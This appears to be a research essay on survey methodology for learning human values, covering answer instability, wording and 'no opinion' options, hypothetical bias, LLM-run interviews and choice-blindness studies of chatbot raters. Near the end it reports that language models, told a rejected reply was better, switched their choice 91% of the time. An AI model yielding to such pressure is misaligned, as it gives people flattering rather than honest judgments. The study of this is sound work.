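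Answering carefully takes effort, and respondents usually get little in return. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described how respondents save effort by *satisficing*, or giving an acceptable answer instead of working out their best one. They may think of one reason and stop, or click something that looks reasonable without any recall or judgment. Satisficing is more tempting when a question is hard, which happens more often for people who are unsure of their preferences.

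Jenke and King imitated this by limiting how long people could spend choosing between two political candidates. About half of the people given two seconds changed their choice when the same pair came up again, as often as if they had tossed a coin. Of those given six seconds, 26% did. In a comparison of people who took as long as they liked, extra time stopped helping after about ten seconds and 22% still changed their choice, so haste explains only part of the inconsistency.

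Random clicking adds noise, but other shortcuts bias answers in one direction. Some people take the first option they see, and some agree with whatever the question proposes. Burone and Leitner's results may show people agreeing by habit. In the group first offered a 50% cut in spending, 28% accepted it and then a 75% cut. When people in this group later named their own limits, no more than 20% of those who gave a usable figure set them above 67%. Some may have changed their minds, but a habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern.

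People also want to make a good impression. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll found that 37% of black Americans approved of President Reagan. Shortly afterwards a *Washington Post* poll found that 23% did. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told respondents that the survey was about the attitudes of black Americans. Some respondents may have hidden their approval to avoid embarrassment, which would be an error in reporting. Zaller and Feldman suggest that the interviewers may instead have reminded respondents who were unsure what they thought of Reagan to consider what his presidency meant for black Americans, so that they gave it more weight. If so, these respondents reported their judgment honestly, but the interviewer had influenced what they recalled when forming it.

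*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice is real. A respondent who agrees to live on half their usual budget can sound generous without losing any money or working out which bills would go unpaid. Researchers can compare promises with payments for ordinary goods and donations, and people often promise more than they pay. Burone and Leitner couldn't make that comparison, because nobody can buy a year of perfect health. The kidney survey has the same problem, because its respondents never decide who gets an organ.

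### Three explanations for unstable opinions

Jenke and King found that, across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again a few minutes later. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what such changes mean.

The argument began with Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. As Smith recounts, people's positions in one interview only weakly predicted their positions two years later, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 (1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none). The correlations over four years were about as high as those over two, but they should have been lower if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some respondents had fixed opinions and always repeated them, while the rest had *non-attitudes*, meaning they had no view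 on the question and picked an answer more or less at random, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. This model almost perfectly fit the answers to a question about the government's role in housing and electric power.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency in Converse's data to vague questions and answer options. He argued that people have stable opinions but can't tell exactly which answer matches them, so they pick a slightly different one each time. If he is right, their answers should scatter around a fixed point, and a clearer question should reduce the scatter.

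Zaller and Feldman propose that people answer survey questions by sampling from conflicting considerations. If 80% of a person's considerations favour one side, and they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will take that side 80% of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If they think of three considerations and go with the majority, they will take their usual side 90% of the time, and two answers will agree 81% of the time. People who think of more considerations should therefore be more consistent, and people whose considerations are evenly balanced should be the least consistent.

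These accounts are difficult to tell apart by repeating a question. Jenke and King's finding that 23% of people changed their answer would fit 46% of people tossing a coin and the rest never changing, since half of the coin-tossers would repeat their answer by chance. It would also fit everyone having a favourite answer and giving it 87% of the time. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because about 65% of people would give the same answer all three times in either case. Asking ten times would separate the two, provided that people didn't remember their earlier answers. In the coin-toss case, 54% would give the same answer every time, compared with 24% if everyone wavered equally.

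Even ten repetitions wouldn't distinguish Achen's account from Zaller and Feldman's, because both allow a person to have a usual answer and sometimes depart from it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the survey. If Achen is right, clearer wording should make answers more consistent. If Zaller and Feldman are right, new reminders should push answers in a predictable direction, as order effects do among torn respondents.

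Later evidence makes it unlikely that vague wording is the main reason people change their answers. Jenke and King took four questions from a 2008 election survey and compared each with an improved version that fixed problems such as missing labels or asking two things at once. People changed their answers slightly more often on two of the improved questions and slightly less often on the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

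Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested the vagueness account another way. They averaged each person's answers to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976, which should cancel out much of the error from any one question. Among people who could say which presidential candidate was more liberal on all four issues, the averages from the two years had a correlation of 0.88. Among people who couldn't do this on any of the four, the correlation was 0.36. Both groups answered the same questions, so vague wording can't easily explain the difference, although a defender of Achen could reply that the same words are vaguer to someone who knows less. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They don't claim that knowing the candidates' positions makes people's views stable,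 since people who already care about an issue have more reason to find out where the candidates stand.

Converse's division into two groups also looks too sharp. In the 1987 study, people whose remarks about job guarantees were evenly split between the two sides gave the same answer a month later only 50% of the time, compared with around 80% for those whose remarks leaned one way and 91% for those whose remarks all favored one side. The evenly split group had only seven members, but the other two issues showed a similar pattern. Someone who has thought a great deal about an issue but is evenly torn can thus answer as randomly as someone with no view at all. Maya's answers would look just like those of Nina, who has never thought about who should get a kidney.

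Asking people about their doubts in a single interview might not reveal those doubts either. Zaller and Feldman could predict who would change their answer when they counted conflicting remarks across both interviews, but conflicting remarks within a single interview predicted almost nothing. Like the teacher, many people seem to have seen only one side of the issue in each interview.

Zaller and Feldman's model implies that people who stop to think before answering should give steadier answers, because they draw on more considerations. But the 1987 study found no such improvement, and less politically aware people became less consistent. On job guarantees, the correlation between their two answers was 0.68 when they answered in the usual way and 0.45 when they talked about the issue first. The comparison was not quite fair, because only the people who answered in the usual way were explicitly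 given the chance to say they weren't interested, and many of those with the weakest views probably took it. But experiments by the psychologist Tim Wilson also found that explaining their reasons can make people's reported attitudes less reliable, perhaps because they focus on reasons that are easy to put into words and give less weight to their feelings.

Jenke and King think all three accounts leave out something more basic, which is that people are partly random. When they asked a question twice, with the same reminder before it each time, people were no more consistent than usual. In another experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better candidate and asked them to vote for four separate offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, yet 45% of people split their votes between A and B. These voters knew which candidate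 was more likely to be better, so their choices are hard to explain by a confusing question or a missing opinion. Some may have split their votes on purpose to hedge. Jenke and King also accept that Zaller and Feldman's sampling could still be one source of the randomness, because a single repeated reminder doesn't control what else comes to mind.

Sampling from conflicting considerations seems to explain the most, because it accounts for both why torn people's answers are unstable and why earlier questions affect them. Converse was probably right about some respondents, and some randomness would probably remain however well researchers wrote their questions. Averaging Maya's answers over many days would also give a different result under each account. If Achen is right, the average approaches her opinion. If she has a non-attitude, it approaches an even split, from which a researcher would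 learn nothing about the patients. If Zaller and Feldman are right, it approaches the balance of her considerations, tilted toward those the survey keeps bringing to mind.

### Which errors averaging removes

In the table, averaging means collecting more answers to the same question in the same format, whether from one person or from many.

| Source of error | Noise or bias | Does averaging remove it? |
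|---|---|---|
| Reading a word differently from what the researcher meant | Bias if the person always reads it that way, noise if their reading varies | Only if the reading varies |
| Chance differences in what comes to mind | Noise | Yes, leaving the balance of the person's considerations |
| Question order | Bias | No |
| Framing | Bias | No |
| Choosing versus pricing (preference reversals) | Bias toward whatever the format emphasises | No |
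| Anchoring on a starting figure | Bias | No |
| Satisficing by clicking at random | Noise | Only partly, because random clicks pull the total toward an even split |
| Satisficing by taking the first option | Bias | No |
| Agreeing by habit | Bias | No |
| Wishing to look good | Bias | No |
| Hypothetical bias | Bias | No |

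## Wording questions and offering answers that reduce error

A survey designer has to deal with anchoring, framing effects and a habit of saying yes before the survey starts, because collecting more answers doesn't remove them. A designer who wants to learn who people think should get a kidney, for example, has to choose what to ask about, how people should respond and which answers to allow. Most of these choices prevent one error but make another more likely.

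### Concrete cases or general principles

The designer could ask how much dependents should count compared with extra years of life, or describe two patients and ask who should get the kidney. People usually find specific cases easier. When Jenke and King asked people to choose between two election candidates, 26% changed their answer when asked again. About twice that share changed their answer to the general question about environmental regulation, although that question also offered more possible answers.

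Cases can also contain more than people can take in. In an example that Jenke and King presented in September 2026, each candidate comes with thirteen facts, including age, party, family and views on abortion. People spent an average of about 15 seconds on such a question, which is probably too little to weigh all thirteen. Many presumably went by a few facts, and a single answer doesn't show which ones. Researchers work this out by varying the facts at random across many pairs of candidates and seeing which changes affect people's choices, but that takes many questions.

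If the system will follow a published rule, the designer should ask about the rule as well. People who chose patient A may still object to the rule that best predicts their choices.

### Comparisons or ratings

Each rating gives more information than a choice between two options. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) cites a simulation in which 125 people naming their own price gave as precise an average as 200 people saying yes or no to a set price. A rating also lets an unsure person give two chatbot replies the same score, whereas a comparison with only two options makes them pick one, so a tie is recorded as a preference.

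Economists nevertheless favour yes-or-no questions because they give people less reason to misreport. If a city asks residents for the most they would pay for a new park, those who want the park and expect the city to add up the figures have a reason to exaggerate, while those who expect a bill for the amount they name have a reason to understate it. If the city instead asks whether they would vote for the park at a tax of €50, their answer can only raise or lower the chance of getting the park at that price, so they may as well be honest. People who rate chatbot replies can also have a reason to exaggerate. A rater who wants stricter chatbots can give a mildly harmful reply the maximum harm score, but in a comparison they can only say which of two replies is worse.

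The disadvantage is that a yes or no shows only whether the person values the park at more or less than €50. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, examined 120 data sets from surveys of this type, with about 71 respondents per price on average. In 22% of the comparisons between prices, more people said yes at the higher price than at the lower one. The researchers suggest that this may be chance in small samples.

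People sometimes rank the same options differently when they choose between them than when they rate each one, so the designer should also consider how the system will use the answers. A system that must pick one of two patients needs comparisons. Ratings suit a system that must decide whether a reply is harmful enough to block, since the worse of two replies may still be harmless.

### Labels and order

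On an unlabelled scale from 1 to 7, one rater's 5 may mean the same as another's 6. Labels such as "slightly harmful" give everyone the same reference points, but they may not make each person's answers more consistent. Jenke and King rewrote four election questions, adding labels to the two that lacked them, and the labels made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers.

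Labels may still be useful. As Jenke and King point out, an improvement that shifts a person's first and second answers equally can't affect how often the two differ. In their example, adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion might move many people toward the pro-life answer, but it would do so both times. Asking a question twice is therefore a poor way to test whether a change in wording has removed a bias.

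Randomising the order of the options takes little effort, works well against a habit of picking the first one, and shows how large that habit is. If patient A gets 60% of the votes when shown on the left of the screen and 50% when shown on the right, position makes a ten-point difference, and averaging the two results cancels it out. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, randomised the order of "support" and "oppose" and always put "don't know" last.

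Randomising the order of whole questions is less satisfactory. In the survey about communist journalists, averaging the results from the two orders gives a level of support that neither order produced. If an early question reminds people of something relevant, the designer has to decide whether to remind everyone or no one. One option is to give everyone the main considerations on both sides, although this goes beyond wording and starts to help people form a view.

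### Whether to offer "no opinion"

If Nina, who has no view on the kidney patients, could answer "no opinion", the system would not have to infer a nonexistent reason for her choice. A 1979 study by Schuman and Presser, which Elkjær and Wlezien cite, found that many people answered "don't know" when a survey offered that option.

Elkjær and Wlezien surveyed 4,810 Americans on eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and the federal estate tax, and offered "don't know" to a random half. Later they repeated three of the questions and switched which half could say "don't know". One respondent who had first answered "don't know" about the estate tax then had to support or oppose it, and wrote to the researchers that this answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

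Many survey organisations still leave out a "no opinion" option, largely because of *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002), which analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. If only people without opinions chose "no opinion", offering it should have improved the quality of the remaining answers. It did not, so the surveys lost answers without improving their data. Krosnick and his colleagues concluded that the option invites satisficing, because it lets people who do have a view avoid the effort of expressing it. The least educated respondents and those who answered secretly were the most likely to choose it.

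Neither of those patterns shows why people chose "don't know." People with less education may put less effort into a survey, but they may also know less about the issue. Answering in secret makes it easier both to be lazy and to admit ignorance. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore looked at how sure people were of the answers they did give. They expected people without a "don't know" option to be less sure, because some would be guessing, and they were. This would happen if the option removed guesses, but it could also result from laziness, since people with weak views are probably the most tempted to skip a question.

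Offering a "no opinion" option made little difference to the results on most issues. Where it mattered, it generally moved them by one to three percentage points, mainly among less informed people and on issues that get little public attention. But a small overall effect can hide a larger error about particular groups. Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of the people who have a view support a policy. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second have no view and answer at random, measured support will be 68% in the first and 62% in the second. A system trained on those answers would learn that the groups have different values, although they differ only in how many people guessed.

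Leaving out a "no opinion" option is thus fairly safe on familiar issues, but few people have ever thought about kidney allocation. Leaving it out is also riskier for a developer than for a pollster, because a pollster mostly needs the overall balance of opinion, while a value-learning system is designed to infer a reason behind every answer.

### Why people decline to choose a patient

Someone may also decline because they think the patients have equal claims, or because they are torn. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues studied such cases in *Indecision Modeling*. Their respondents saw pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In a pilot study with 15 pairs, 60 people had to choose one patient from each pair, and another 62 could "flip a coin" instead.

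The second group flipped a coin 30% of the time. Researchers often assume that such answers mean the options are about equal. If so, they could discard the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues tested both methods by comparing the results with those of the group that had to choose, which gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. The second group's share was 89% with the coin flips discarded and 77% with them split. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant.

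These figures also suggest that, if the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient had there been no coin. People who would rather not choose apparently still lean one way, though less strongly than the rest. Krosnick and his co-authors were therefore right that an option to decline can hide real preferences. But when a survey forces a choice, researchers can't tell which people would rather not have chosen.

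For the main study, McElfresh and colleagues turned five explanations of indecision into formulas. In the simplest, people flip a coin when the patients are too close in value:

P(coin flip) = exp(λ)/(exp(d) + exp(-d) + exp(λ))

Here d is the difference in value between the patients, and λ is how readily the person declines to choose. If λ is 1, the person flips a coin 58% of the time when the patients have equal value and 27% of the time when d is 2. The other explanations replace the terms in the formula. For example, one makes a coin flip more likely when both patients have high values.

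Two groups of 132 people each judged 40 pairs, again with and without the coin. The researchers fitted every formula to half of each person's answers and checked how well it predicted the other half. They left out 26 people who could have flipped a coin but never did.

| Explanation for declining to choose | Best fit for, with a coin (106 people) | Best fit for, without a coin (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
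| The patients are too close in value | 29 | 26 |
| The patients are too far apart in value | 11 | 31 |
| Neither patient has a high enough value | 8 | 1 |
| Both patients have high values | 22 | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |

A small neural network, which finds patterns without explaining them, did best for 30 people with a coin-flip option and 61 without one. A standard choice formula or random clicking fit a few people best. Each person's result is weak evidence because it rests on only 20 answers. But no single explanation covers most people, so a system that treats every coin flip as a sign that the two options are equal will often be wrong.

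The forced answers provide very little evidence about why people would have declined to choose. Without the option to flip a coin, "too close" and "too far apart" predicted the typical person's choices equally well, though they are opposites. It is surprising that the last explanation performed poorly, since being torn between a younger patient and one with more dependents seems a common reason to hesitate. The cause may be its strict formula, which requires one patient to be better on every feature. McElfresh and colleagues note that other versions are possible.

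"Flip a coin" is also an ambiguous answer. It could come from someone who can't decide, someone who doesn't want to play God, or someone with the firm view that a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney. A designer could separate these by offering:

- The two patients have equally strong claims.
- I can't decide between them.
- I don't know enough to have an opinion.
- A lottery should decide.

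The survey could then ask undecided people which way they lean, and accept "neither" as an answer. This would keep the weak preferences that Krosnick and his co-authors worried about losing, without recording them as firm ones. But it would also make the survey longer, which may itself encourage people to take shortcuts.

Answer options also affect the values that researchers measure in language models. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 general values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose what to do in concrete dilemmas. They ranked the values separately for each task and correlated the two rankings. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions. When models could give such answers in the dilemmas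 too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

The final drop occurred partly because Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers, and some models gave so few other answers that little remained to rank. People may not respond to the extra options as language models do, but a designer who discards people's neutral answers can also be left with too few answers to rank.

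### Making people answer as if it mattered

Few of these surveys affect real decisions, which can lead to hypothetical bias in the answers. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues review ways to reduce this bias before people answer in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. Researchers can warn people that others tend to overstate what they would pay, ask them to take an oath to answer truthfully, remind them of their budget, give them time to think, or tell them that their answers may influence a real decision. The evidence suggests that these methods usually help, but not always, and Haghani and colleagues recommend using at least one as standard practice.

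Researchers differ in what they count as a real choice. Haghani and colleagues found 39 comparisons of hypothetical answers with choices in experiments that had some real consequences, but only seven with choices that people made in ordinary life without researchers influencing them. A method that brings survey answers closer to choices made in a laboratory may not bring them closer to everyday behaviour.

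Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, object to the concept of hypothetical bias. They argue that economists should ask instead whether a survey is *consequential*, meaning that respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. Respondents to a consequential survey have reasons to answer one way or another, and economists can work out those reasons. When a survey is inconsequential, every answer serves the respondent equally well, so economic theory can't predict which one they will give. Economists therefore can't learn anything about consequential surveys from experiments that compare inconsequential questions with real payments.

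The gap between what people say they would donate and what they actually donate can be a misleading measure of survey error. Suppose a survey asks whether you would give money to create a nature reserve. Saying yes makes an appeal more likely, and you can decide later whether to give, so you have a reason to overstate your interest. Once the appeal starts, you have a reason to let other people pay. Your survey answer then overstates what the reserve is worth to you and your donation understates it, so the difference between them doesn't measure the error in either.

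Carson and Groves also criticise warning scripts. Telling people that others say they will pay and then don't may lead them to suspect that the product is poor, or that they can avoid paying too. They prefer a milder script that asks people to consider whether they could really afford the payment, because it encourages careful answers. But this script draws attention to the cost and not the benefits, so it tends to lower the stated amounts. Researchers who assume that hypothetical answers are too high will count any reduction as a success.

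This is a strong objection to treating every gap as bias, but it is less useful for kidney surveys run purely for research. If respondents think their answers will have no effect, Carson and Groves's theory doesn't predict what they will say. The US transplant network could truthfully tell people that their answers would inform its discussions of allocation policy, and an AI developer can tell raters that their answers will train a model. This gives people a reason to answer carefully, but also a reason to exaggerate if the format allows it, which is another argument for comparisons.

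Zawojska and Krawczyk tested a way to reward honesty even when a question is hypothetical. They first asked people in Warsaw to split 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a charity that plants forests, and carried out the split for a few people chosen at random. They then asked each person the most they would pay in extra tax each year for solar panels in public places. In one version of the survey, the researchers explained that some people's donations would be replaced by the average donation of those who named a similar amount for the solar panels. Someone who pretended to care about solar power might then be grouped with generous donors and give more to the charity than they wanted to.

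Among the 195 people in the analysis, the average stated payment was 300 zloty with this scheme and 198 without it. Rewarding honesty raised the stated amounts, even though researchers usually expect hypothetical answers to be too high. Zawojska and Krawczyk note that the payment was hypothetical in both versions, and that an earlier study of open-ended questions also found higher amounts when people had an incentive to be honest. They acknowledge that they can't check which figure is more accurate, because nobody knows the respondents' true preferences.

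The incentive itself may not have made the difference. It works only if people expect those who would pay more for solar panels to give more to the forest. The two amounts were only weakly correlated (0.145), and only about half of the people in a follow-up survey expected a positive correlation. The scheme was also harder to follow. The share who said they definitely understood the instructions fell from 81% to 58%, and the median time to finish the survey rose from 6.0 to 8.6 minutes.

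Someone who is unsure may already be answering honestly. An oath or a reward can discourage Nina from pretending to have a view, but it can't give her one. People were no more certain of their answers with the scheme than without it.

### How far wording can go

Jenke and King found that about 23% of people change their answer to a two-option question, which suggests a limit to what better wording can achieve. The figure has hardly changed in 75 years of research on survey design. In a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, between 11% and 33% changed their reported vote choice within a month, a range with a midpoint of 22%. Jenke and King made answers less consistent through wording alone, but only with questions far more confusing than any they had seen in use, such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?"

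The 23% figure is an average for fairly demanding questions about policies and candidates, not a fixed minimum. Jenke and King advise designers to simplify questions where possible, and to identify difficult ones by measuring average answering times in a small trial. But a kidney question is hard because it makes people trade one person's interests against another's. A designer could get steadier answers by describing patients who differ only in age, but would then learn nothing about how people weigh age against dependents.

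Excluding distracted people doesn't solve the problem either. Jenke and King asked people how preoccupied they had been with worries about money, health, work or family just before the survey. About 34% of those who said "very" changed their answer, but so did 21% of those who said "not at all". About a third of respondents said they were very or fairly preoccupied. A developer who dropped them all would get slightly steadier answers from a less worried group, whose values may differ.

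The remaining inconsistency distorts the results even if it favours neither option. Suppose 70% of people usually choose patient A, 30% usually choose B, and everyone departs from their usual answer 13% of the time, which would produce roughly the 23% inconsistency that Jenke and King found. The survey would show 65% support for A, and the Bradley-Terry estimate of the value difference would fall from 0.85 to 0.61. To correct for this, a researcher has to know how often people depart from their usual answer, which is one reason Jenke and King recommend asking the most important question twice.

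## Helping people form a view before recording it

Better wording can't uncover a preference a person doesn't have. If Maya has never worked out how much a dependent should count against ten extra years of life, she may need time, information or someone to think with before she has an answer worth recording. Researchers have developed several ways to help, but each could also lead her to adopt the helper's view and report it as her own.

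In *Knowing What You Want* (1988), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein made an early case for helping people form a view before recording it. They studied *labile* values, which change easily with the way someone asks about them. Questions can alter the opinions of people who don't know what they want, although researchers usually assume that careful questions only reveal opinions. A question can confuse these people, which adds random error, or hint at a correct answer, which adds bias. It can also make their views look more extreme than they are, by suggesting that they have a clear opinion.

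Because interviewers affect such answers anyway, Fischhoff and his co-authors favoured an interactive procedure, in which the interviewer openly helps the person form values and put them into words. They warned that even great care might not remove deep inconsistencies. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) add that people work out specific preferences from more basic values, using cues that may be helpful or manipulative. People do this better when they understand what is influencing them. For example, an interviewer could guard against framing effects by showing Maya both the survival rate and the death rate for a transplant.

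### Building a value from its parts

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, applied this idea to surveys that ask what people would pay for cleaner air or a protected wetland. They compared a good survey designer to an architect who builds a defensible value with the respondent, rather than an archaeologist who digs up an existing one.

A 1979 experiment asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. The first group rated an alcohol-related death at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89, which makes it worth either $910,000 or $8,900. Yet the groups agreed almost perfectly on which deaths were worse. People seem to have had firm views about how the deaths compared but no view about their dollar value. A survey that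 asked only for a dollar figure would have missed those comparative judgments.

Gregory and colleagues recommend asking about the parts of a complicated question separately and then combining the answers, because people who judge a complicated option as a whole tend to use fewer of its features than they think. Suppose Maya says that having a dependent should count as much as five extra years of life, and each year on the waiting list as much as one extra year of life. Patient A gets five points for the dependent and two for the longer wait, while patient B gets ten for the extra years of life. By her own weights, she should choose B. If she chose A, the interviewer can show her the conflict and explain that A comes out ahead only if a dependent counts for more than eight extra years of life. She might change the weight, change her choice or decide that she can't trade a dependent against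 years of life.

There is no market price to check the result against, so Gregory and colleagues judge a method by its procedure, which should, for example, cover the features that matter to people, keep refusals low and exclude irrelevant considerations. The last requirement gives the interviewer a lot of power. Gregory and colleagues suspect that people would pay different amounts to restore a habitat depending on who damaged it, although the law treats blame as irrelevant to the habitat's value. In a kidney survey, someone would similarly have to decide whether a patient's past drinking may count.

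### Asking for reasons

Choosing first and then explaining the choice takes respondents less effort than weighing every feature. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied how to combine people's choices with their explanations. They used a 2020 survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality, such as leaving energy to the market or having the municipality take the lead. Of these respondents, 876 wrote at least one reason for their choices.

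To infer values from the points alone, the researchers linked each policy to the values its supporters often mentioned, and credited a person's points to those values. But supporters of all six policies often mentioned cost-effectiveness, so it ranked first, or tied for first, for every participant, however they divided their points.

The researchers' preferred method gives priority to people's stated reasons when they conflict with the points. If someone supports a policy linked to cost-effectiveness and cooperation but gives only cooperation as a reason, the method drops the link to cost-effectiveness for that person. This follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. So if people have thought about a choice, their values should appear in their explanation of it.

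Two evaluators read participants' points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where they agreed, a method that combined reasons and points matched their judgment 2.6 times as often as the points-only method did. But they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and they had read the same reasons that the method relies on. The result shows that the method interprets explanations roughly as a human reader would, but not that the explanations reflect participants' values, since nobody checked with the participants.

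Liscio and colleagues propose a system that would eventually contact the people whose points and reasons conflict most and ask whether it had understood them. Participants could correct the system's interpretation, add a reason or change their choice. The researchers could only simulate this on the finished survey, using existing labels in place of replies. Picking people by how much their points and reasons conflicted worked no better than picking them at random, perhaps because it tended to select people who had written little. The simulation also couldn't show whether a conversation would help anyone resolve a real conflict. Tim Wilson found that explaining one's reasons can make reported attitudes less reliable, which suggests that a conversation sometimes wouldn't help.

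### Interviews by a language model

Few surveys could afford to have a trained interviewer talk to every respondent, but a language model can do it cheaply. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The model chose each question based on the previous answers. In one interview about bread, it asked whether stealing was justified to feed a starving child, and the person thought it was. It then asked about someone who could afford the bread but found the store closed, and the person thought stealing was not justified in that case.

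After the interview, people judged new cases, and GPT-4 used the interview to predict their judgments. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. Interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and people generally found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference for moral judgments could have been due to chance.

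The paragraphs sometimes failed because people didn't know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". A concrete example can reveal such a gap before the system learns the wrong rule.

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that more directly encourages people to reconsider. They asked 21 people what it means for a computer-controlled character to be respectful. The character collects apples on a small grid where it and three others each own an orchard. The conversation goes as follows:

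1. The system shows the person a few varied clips of the character's behaviour. For each one, they say whether it is respectful and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether it picks up garbage or takes other characters' apples.
3. The person accepts or corrects the guess, considers the suggestions and can judge the clips again.
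4. The system asks about a clip that it finds hard to classify.
5. The language model uses the whole conversation to predict the person's judgments of new clips.

The predictions were right 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version that used only the answers from the first step was right 59% of the time. In a second study, nine people judged whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the figures were 65% and 53%. The gain may come partly from having more information to learn from, not only from clearer thinking. A small neural network trained instead on 30 of each person's judgments did worse than the conversation for respect (59%) but better for the car (79%). Conversation thus seems most useful for vague concepts that people define differently, such as respect, which only one pair of participants judged using the same set of features.

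Many participants said their definition of respect had changed during the session. At least five credited the system's guesses and suggestions, and some said it had made them consider things they hadn't thought of. The system may have helped them understand what they cared about. But the judgments used to test the system came after the conversation, so it may have been predicting a definition it had supplied. No group judged the clips without having the conversation first, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

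### Learning and discussing with other people

In deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, participants form their views with help from many people. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give the participants briefing materials that advocates on different sides have checked for balance. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with neutral moderators, question experts who disagree with each other, and fill in the same survey again. They don't have to reach a consensus.

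In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing policy proposals at an event called America in One Room, while more than 800 others answered the same questions without attending. On most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together. The comparison group matters because opinions can also change with the news.

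Deliberative polling comes close to asking what people would think if they were better informed. The debates between AI systems that Irving and Askell discuss have a similar aim. The disadvantage for a value-learning system is that people encounter information, arguments and social pressure together, so the system can't determine which of them changed an answer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) also cites older studies in which groups, after discussion, reached positions more extreme than the average of their members' original views. In those studies, people who took part in a discussion changed more than people who listened to a recording of one.

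### When the helper supplies the preference

All these methods assume that people would notice if the recorded view were not theirs. *Choice blindness* experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. The researchers then secretly replaced some statements with their opposites, using a slip of paper that peeled off the form. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

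Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal of their answers, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal. Still, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale.

People's explanations did not reveal that their ratings had been reversed. Independent readers estimated each person's rating from a transcript of what they had said. These estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings and 0.59 with ordinary ones, so people defended the reversed ratings at least as recognisably as their own. Any method that trusts reasons over choices would therefore have recorded the reversed rating as the person's view.

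Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real attitudes. The survey covered some of the most prominent moral disputes in Sweden, so it would be odd if half the population had no opinion on them. Many participants may have seen merit in both sides and argued for whichever one they believed they had chosen.

The same thing can happen when people rate chatbots. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two replies and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and participants didn't report 91% of these swaps. The page didn't show the two replies side by side, which made the swap harder to spot. Some people also gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. The result suggests that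 asking raters to confirm or explain a recorded choice is a poor way to catch mistakes. The 91% isn't an error rate for existing data, because ordinary rating tasks don't swap people's choices.

Language models would not be a safe substitute for these raters. Wu had thirteen models compare replies, then told them the reply they hadn't chosen was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time.

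A planted answer can also last. Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people on a Swedish university campus about political issues such as school policy, and secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. People corrected about half of these. When they accepted an altered answer, their view was still on the altered side 73% of the time a few minutes later and 41% of the time a week later. People switched sides on only 11% and 12% of their unaltered answers over the same periods.

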